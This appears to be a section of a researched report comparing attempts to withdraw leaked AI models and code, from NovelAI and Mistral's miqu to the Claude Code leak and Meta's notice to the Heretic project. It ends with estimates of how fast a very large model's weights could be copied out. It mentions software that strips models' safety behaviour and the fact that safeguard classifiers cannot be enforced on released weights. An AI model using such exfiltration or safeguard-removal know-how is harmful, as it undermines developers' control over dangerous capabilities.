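The security argument is stronger for Muse Wonder Full than it was for LLaMA. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards reached the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats, according to Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*. Meta rated the risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous requests and answers. Meta can run these on its own servers, but it can't make somebody with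 a copy of the weights run them. For Muse Spark Open, it could only recommend in the model card that people add their own guardrails.

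## How have other attempts to withdraw AI models or code gone?

Other developers had requested takedowns of AI models before Meta did. Hugging Face's *Takedown notices*, a dated list of requests the company has received, has five entries older than Meta's request about LLaMA. The oldest, from June 2022, came from Silero, which makes speech software. Another, judging by its file name, concerned a synthetic voice of Xi Jinping. Two entries from autumn 2022 are more like the LLaMA case because companies that made image generators were trying to get weights removed.

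### The NovelAI leak

NovelAI is an online service for writing stories and generating pictures, run by the American company Anlatan. In October 2022 the weights of its image generator leaked, along with some of the company's private code.

Anlatan's best-documented complaint is a notice that GitHub (2022) published on 30 November. In it, the company asked GitHub to remove a project called ImageAI-4chan-lowvram-ver and 23 individually listed forks. The project linked to downloads of the leaked files, as Shawn Presser's llama-dl did four months later. But it also contained a copy of hydra, part of the software that ran Anlatan's service, and Anlatan gave the folder's address. Meta's contractor had no copied files to identify when it complained about llama-dl.

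Anlatan also used the wording of GitHub's form to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the information in its notice was accurate, while Meta's contractor swore only that it had authority to act. GitHub gave at least some of the repository owners a chance to make changes before it disabled anything.

Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had found the same user distributing its model and code. The user had probably also renamed the project, perhaps to make it less conspicuous. Sixteen of the 23 forks had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven had "ImageAI", and a fork normally takes the name the original has when the fork is made.

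GitHub was the third site to receive a complaint from Anlatan that month. Hugging Face lists a request from NovelAI on 22 November. Anlatan also seems to have complained to Google on 12 November about people using Colab, Google's service for running code in a web browser, to distribute the weights. The evidence for the Google complaints is second-hand. In a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, an anonymous user quoted two notices and gave their numbers in Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests. Other users dismissed the post as spam, partly because it implied that Anlatan had complained about a different model. The notices are still probably genuine, because they contain details that few people would invent, such as Anlatan's explanation in one that Google's form would not accept the address of a Colab page.

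Nobody seems to have recorded how many copies of NovelAI's weights survived the notices. The second complaint about the same user suggests the first did not deter everyone.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 20 October 2022, Stability AI complained about the video software company Runway openly publishing version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on Hugging Face. Stability AI had not yet released that version. Several groups had developed Stable Diffusion together, including both companies and a university laboratory in Munich.

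Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee announced the request in a public discussion, said the company did not know what Stability AI and Runway had agreed, and invited both to reply. Runway's chief executive answered that there had been no breach. He wrote that Runway's own researcher had helped to create Stable Diffusion, that the earlier versions had an open licence, and that Stability AI had donated the computing power to retrain the model. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and the model stayed up.

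Hugging Face had not removed anything while it waited for a formal legal request. This gave Runway time to answer in public, and probably gave Stability AI time to see that its complaint was unpopular. Most users in the discussion sided with Runway.

One argument was that nobody could steal any model built on Stable Diffusion, including NovelAI's, because the original licence let everyone copy modified versions. This works fairly well for Runway, which had helped to make the model and chose to publish it. It is much weaker for NovelAI, whose developer, Anlatan, had permission to modify Stable Diffusion and had not released its modified version to anyone. A licence to share a model doesn't normally oblige a company to hand over its private changes.

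### In what sense was LLaMA the first?

In March 2023 Vice called LLaMA's leak the first time that "a major tech firm's proprietary AI model" had become public. Vice was probably right if "major" excludes Anlatan, a small company founded in June 2021, and Stability AI, a start-up whose complaint was not really about a leak. Meta's notices were the first known attempt by a large technology company to get leaked weights removed from the internet.

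Meta's attempt was also larger than Anlatan's. GitHub disabled 403 repositories after Meta's notice, while Anlatan named 24. Anlatan had tried the same approach the previous autumn, sending copyright notices to the companies hosting the files, including one about a GitHub project that linked to the weights. At least one person posted the material again. Meta's staff could have learned from the NovelAI leak that notices to a few websites were unlikely to be enough.

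### Mistral's leak

Mistral, a French company that publishes some of its models and sells access to others, had a leak much like Meta's and hardly tried to undo it. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. It scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. People suspected it was Mistral's because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan wondered if "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

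A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The files were a compressed copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Like Meta, Mistral had trusted outsiders with a complete set of weights, and one of them had passed it on.

Mensch also said that the copy had a watermark. If Mistral marked each customer's copy differently, it could have traced the leak from the files, as one early LLaMA user had suspected Meta of planning to do. Mensch did not explain how he knew the source of the leak, so the watermark may not have helped identify it.

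Mensch proposed a change to the model's Hugging Face page, titled "Might consider attribution", rather than demanding the model's removal. The uploader, miqudev, accepted the change, according to the history of *miqu-1-70b*. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral seemed to have no plans to have the files removed.

Mistral had less to lose from its leak than Meta did in 2023. The leaked model was out of date by the company's own standards, and Mensch used the announcement to hint at a better one. Mistral also depended on the goodwill of developers who liked open models, and had recently released its own Mixtral model through a torrent. A public fight over the leak could have lost Mistral enough support to outweigh any benefit.

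One user asked for the model's removal in a Hugging Face discussion called *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that tolerating a leak would discourage companies from sharing their work. The replies were mostly hostile or mocking. One person promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another said they were putting it on a torrent. They may not have followed through, but a takedown would have failed if even one of them had.

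All three versions of the model, ranging from 25.5 to 48.8 GB, were still on the original page in April 2025, about fifteen months after the leak. Someone had also converted the weights back to an uncompressed format, which made them easier to modify but could not restore the accuracy lost in Mistral's compression.

Other people built on that conversion without hiding where it came from. On the page for wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, an enlarged version, the uploader discloses that the model "contains leaked weights" and jokes that nobody should use it. The uploader also argues that a machine produced the weights, so nobody owns the copyright or can restrict their use. Uploaders of LLaMA had been more cautious, and some promised to delete their copies if Meta complained. wolfram's page was still up in August 2026, though it had only 28 downloads in the previous month.

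### Microsoft and WizardLM 2

On 15 April 2024, a team in China at Microsoft Research Asia announced WizardLM 2 and put the weights on Hugging Face. Within hours, Microsoft tried to withdraw the model by removing it from Hugging Face and GitHub. The team apologised the next day, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. In the apology, reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the team blamed its unfamiliarity with a new release process.

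The missing test was part of a wider review. Microsoft requires approval from its Deployment Safety Board before staff can publish a model, according to an employee quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent content.

The withdrawal came too late. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on both sites, and concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet. Android Authority noted that even the WizardLM team's own Discord server linked to a list of mirrors.

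Microsoft also had no obvious legal ground for pursuing the new copies. *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, a re-upload by alpindale, repeats the team's description of the model and lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which would let anyone redistribute it. Microsoft might have argued that the researchers had no authority to release the model, but it isn't known to have tried.

In July 2026, more than two years later, alpindale's copy had 9,808 downloads in the previous month, about five times as many as the best-known copy of the largest LLaMA model had in the latest available count. Automated software may account for much of either figure.

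Withdrawal may have worked for only one of the three sizes the team had announced. The page by alpindale offers the largest and links to a re-upload of the smallest, but it has no link to a copy of the middle one, which has 70 billion parameters. The team may not have uploaded that model before Microsoft stepped in, in which case nobody outside had been able to download it.

OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, kept offering WizardLM 2 after the withdrawal, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". It also asked Vijil, a testing company, to run a version of the test that Microsoft had missed. Vijil sent the model 9,900 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke insults, threats or sexual content, and used another program to judge the answers. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports a score of 98.33 out of 100 for WizardLM 2 and 89.46 for Mixtral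 8x22B, the Mistral model that Microsoft's team had started from.

OctoAI also seems to have published the wrong total for a smaller Mistral model trained to follow instructions. It reported 92.93, clearly below WizardLM 2, but averaging the nine category scores, as OctoAI did for the other two models, gives 98.49, slightly above WizardLM 2. So WizardLM 2 was probably about as inoffensive as a popular model of the time, and much less offensive than the model it was built on, which anyone could already download. OctoAI and Vijil both had something to sell, and toxicity is only one of the dangers that a safety board would consider. Even so, Microsoft seems to have withdrawn the model because of a missed procedure, and nobody has shown that it was unusually harmful.

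### The early leak of Llama 3.1

Meta had another leak in July 2024, when its largest Llama 3.1 model appeared on 4chan shortly before the official release. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* gives the download size as about 763.84 GB. If that figure is in the binary units that many computers display, it equals about 820 billion bytes, close to the 810 billion expected for 405 billion weights at two bytes each. The leak was therefore probably the complete model.

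A copy on Hugging Face disappeared, apparently because its owner had meant to keep it private. There is no good evidence that Meta sent takedown notices, and it had little reason to, since it was about to let everyone download the same weights.

### Anthropic's notices over Claude Code

The most disruptive of these takedowns involved the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for getting its Claude models to write and edit software on a user's computer. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a public release that let outsiders read the code. About 500,000 lines became public, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Developers copied them to GitHub within hours.

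Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice the same day, much sooner than Meta had acted in 2023. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that the notice covered one repository, posted by the user nirholas, and nearly 100 forks that Anthropic named. But GitHub disabled far more, and many programmers complained that they had lost projects containing no leaked code. Some of these were apparently forks of Claude Code's official public repository. Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removals to the 96 forks it had named, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the wider takedown was "not intentional".

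GitHub probably disabled the whole network of forks at once, as it had with llama-dl. Those forks were mostly copies of a short script, so disabling them probably removed little unrelated work. Doing the same to a popular official project could remove much more, because a single leaked copy can be in the same network as thousands of forks that don't contain the leak.

This mistake also makes the usual figure for the takedown misleading. Freire (2026) wrote in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that Anthropic's notices removed over 8,000 copies of the leaked code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times* treats a similar number as a count of copies. If most of the repositories GitHub disabled were legitimate forks, it removed far fewer copies, perhaps not many more than the 97 Anthropic had named.

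Anthropic's legal position was stronger than Meta's, even though AI had reportedly written about 90% of Claude Code and copyright does not cover the parts that only a machine wrote. Freire, a lawyer, thinks Anthropic could still own a copyright in the choices its engineers made when they selected, arranged and revised the code. Nobody chooses the individual weights of a model in this way.

The notices did not stop the most popular version. Before GitHub had acted, a developer used an AI tool to translate the program into another programming language, Python, and posted the result as claw-code. It collected 100,000 stars in a day, the fastest growth in GitHub's history by Freire's account, and people were still developing it in mid-April. A translated program can infringe copyright if it keeps the original's creative expression, but not if it uses only the ideas and functions, so it would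 have been harder for Anthropic to complain about claw-code than about exact copies. Freire adds that copies remained on decentralised sites, where takedown notices have little effect.

A takedown of code is, in one respect, easier to get around than a takedown of weights. Developers can quickly translate code into another programming language to avoid a copyright claim, but they can't do this with a model's weights. The closest equivalent for LLaMA was OpenLLaMA, whose developers had to train a new model from scratch.

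But Anthropic lost less than Meta did. Claude's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so people who had the program still needed access to Claude or had to connect it to another model. Deleting every copy would not have undone the lasting damage, which came from what competitors could read, including how the program manages its memory, a background mode called KAIROS, and the code names of unreleased models.

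### A leak that the company could stop

OpenAI had an easier time with Sora, its video generator, because the people who leaked it had no copy of the model. In November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora put up a page on Hugging Face that let anyone use it, in protest at what they considered unpaid work. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reported that OpenAI had apparently blocked all the early testers and that Sora was no longer available on Hugging Face.

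The artists had leaked their access to Sora on OpenAI's servers, much as Presser's first script shared access to Meta's server. OpenAI could end the leak by blocking everyone's access, without a copyright claim or help from Hugging Face. This shut out testers who had done nothing wrong, but it did far less harm than losing the weights would have. Videos that people had already made with Sora could still circulate.

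### Meta's notice to Heretic

In May 2026, a company acting for Meta emailed a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, whose software alters the safety behaviour of AI models. The project had published modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Meta had also used a contractor in 2023 to write to GitHub about llama-dl. Unlike the 2023 demands, which went to the websites hosting the files, this notice went to the people who had posted them.

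Heretic complied at once and removed the Llama derivatives from all the model repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar. Its leader, who uses the name p-e-w and the title "Chief Heretic", announced that the project was "recanting" them. The announcement ended with a commitment to AI that is "safe, culturally appropriate" and controlled by those who know what is best for humanity. This is much more likely to be a joke than a sincere commitment, given the project's name and the mock confession, although Techyon's summary, *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, treats it as sincere. The announcement also criticised Meta for developing Llama in a legally and ethically questionable way.

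It is unclear what legal claim Meta made. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that the project had not disclosed the details. Meta could have claimed copyright in the weights, though that claim would have been difficult to make. It could also have relied on the Llama licence, which requires people who break its terms to delete the model. The licence would have been the more natural choice against an identifiable project that had openly used Llama, but this is a guess.

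Meta had offered the original Llama models to the public, so it was objecting to what somebody had done with them rather than trying to keep anything secret. It also needed only one project to comply, and the small group of volunteers behind it had little to gain from a lawsuit over files that made up only part of their work.

The project's removal did not cover copies that other people had already made. To prepare for further complaints, Heretic put a second copy of its software on Codeberg, a code-hosting site in Germany, and planned more. According to Techyon, it was also developing ways for people to get its models without relying on any single company. If this works, Meta's next notice to the project or its hosts may have less effect than the last one.

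### Was LLaMA typical?

The table compares the cases with LLaMA. It leaves out Llama 3.1, which Meta is not known to have tried to withdraw, and Sora, whose weights never became public.

| Case | What got out, and how | Response and legal ground | Time to first known response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and code, from a leak | Copyright notices to at least two hosts | Several weeks | Unclear, but one user posted again after a complaint |
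| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 | Weights, published by a partner | Intellectual property complaint to Hugging Face, then withdrawn | About a day | The model itself |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, probably from an approved user | Copyright complaints to Hugging Face and GitHub | About three days to shut off the link, four to complain | The torrent, a mirror and many other copies |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights, from a customer's employee | Request for attribution, with no legal demand | A few days | The original upload |
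| WizardLM 2, 2024 | Weights, published before a safety test | Microsoft deleted its own copies | Hours | Re-uploads |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code, from a packaging mistake | Copyright notice to GitHub | Same day | A rewritten version and copies elsewhere |
| Heretic, 2026 | Modified Llama models, published by the project | Legal notice to the project, ground undisclosed | Unknown | The project's software and any copies others had made |

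Meta's attempt to withdraw LLaMA went badly, as such attempts typically have, but its use of copyright notices was less typical. Among the other companies whose weights leaked, only Anlatan is known to have sent them. Mistral decided not to, and Microsoft had given the public permission to share its model.

Acting faster than Meta didn't help other companies much. Microsoft fully controlled the official pages for WizardLM 2 and deleted the model within hours, but it couldn't stop copies from spreading because people start downloading a popular release within minutes. Anthropic's notice also arrived on the first day, but claw-code already existed by then. LLaMA spread more slowly because the torrent had few complete copies for a day or more. This delay was partly luck, and Meta didn't take advantage of it.

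These cases probably make withdrawal look more hopeless than it is, because people hear about leaks mainly when they spread. A company that quickly removed a stray upload before anyone copied it would have no reason to announce it. Some of the other entries on Hugging Face's list may be such successes, but the list, which has dates and names, doesn't record whether the material came back.

### Would a much larger model spread as easily?

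Leading models have grown much larger since LLaMA, which might slow down a leak. The 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, which Meta published deliberately, is seven times the size of the LLaMA set. The next table shows download times at two speeds that Presser recorded in 2023, 11 MB a second for the torrent and 40 MB a second for his mirror.

| Files | Size | At 11 MB/s | At 40 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
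| All four LLaMA models, two bytes per weight | 235 GB | 6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 816-billion-parameter model, two bytes per weight | 1,632 GB | 41 hours | 11 hours |
| The same model, one byte per weight | 816 GB | 21 hours | 6 hours |
| The same model, half a byte per weight | 408 GB | 10 hours | 3 hours |

A 41-hour download is inconvenient but would not deter anyone who really wanted the model. The files would fit on a two-terabyte drive, and a torrent program can pause and resume the download. Compression would shorten the wait, as it did for people who downloaded smaller versions of LLaMA. A server receiving data at 200 MB a second, the speed of Meta's leaked link, could download even the full-size files in less than two and a half hours.

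File size would matter most at the beginning of a leak. If one person had the only copy outside the company and could upload at 11 MB a second, nobody else could have a complete copy for at least 41 hours, however many people joined the torrent, compared with six hours for the LLaMA set. During that time the company could still stop the leak by finding the source. The delay would shrink to ten hours if the leaker first compressed the model to half a byte per weight, and would almost disappear if they used a fast server.

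At ten cents per gigabyte of outgoing data, one full download would also cost the host about $163, compared with $23.50 for LLaMA. A volunteer could avoid this charge by using a torrent or a storage service like the one Presser chose.

The hardware needed to run the model is a bigger obstacle. Even at half a byte per weight, an 816-billion-parameter model needs 408 GB of memory for its weights alone. The largest LLaMA model needed about a tenth of that in the compressed form hobbyists used, and the smallest fitted on an ordinary laptop. Muse Spark Open uses only some of its weights for each token, which reduces calculation, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so the computer needs fast access to all of them. Meta's demonstration on two Apple desktops showed that this is possible at home, but few people own nearly that much memory.

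Large companies face the same constraint on a different scale. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* quotes Meta as saying that it reduced the precision of the 405-billion-parameter model so that it could run on a single server. One early LLaMA user rented a machine for $1.50 an hour. Someone with a leaked model twice the size of the 405-billion-parameter one could also rent a suitable machine by the hour, but would pay considerably more.

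The hardware needed to run a leaked model is now a bigger obstacle than the size of the files to be copied. LLaMA became popular because thousands of people could experiment with it on equipment they already had. With a model of 816 billion parameters, most of them would have to rely on a company to run it for them, such as OctoAI, which hosted WizardLM 2. A developer can send a legal demand to a company much more easily than to an anonymous person who has a copy. A company hosting stolen weights would also lack the open licence that OctoAI could rely on.

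Criminal groups, governments and well-funded companies could still run the leaked model privately. They could also use it to train a smaller model for everyone else, as Meta did when it made the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. A model that size takes up 15 GB at half a byte per weight, about as much as the smallest LLaMA did when it leaked.
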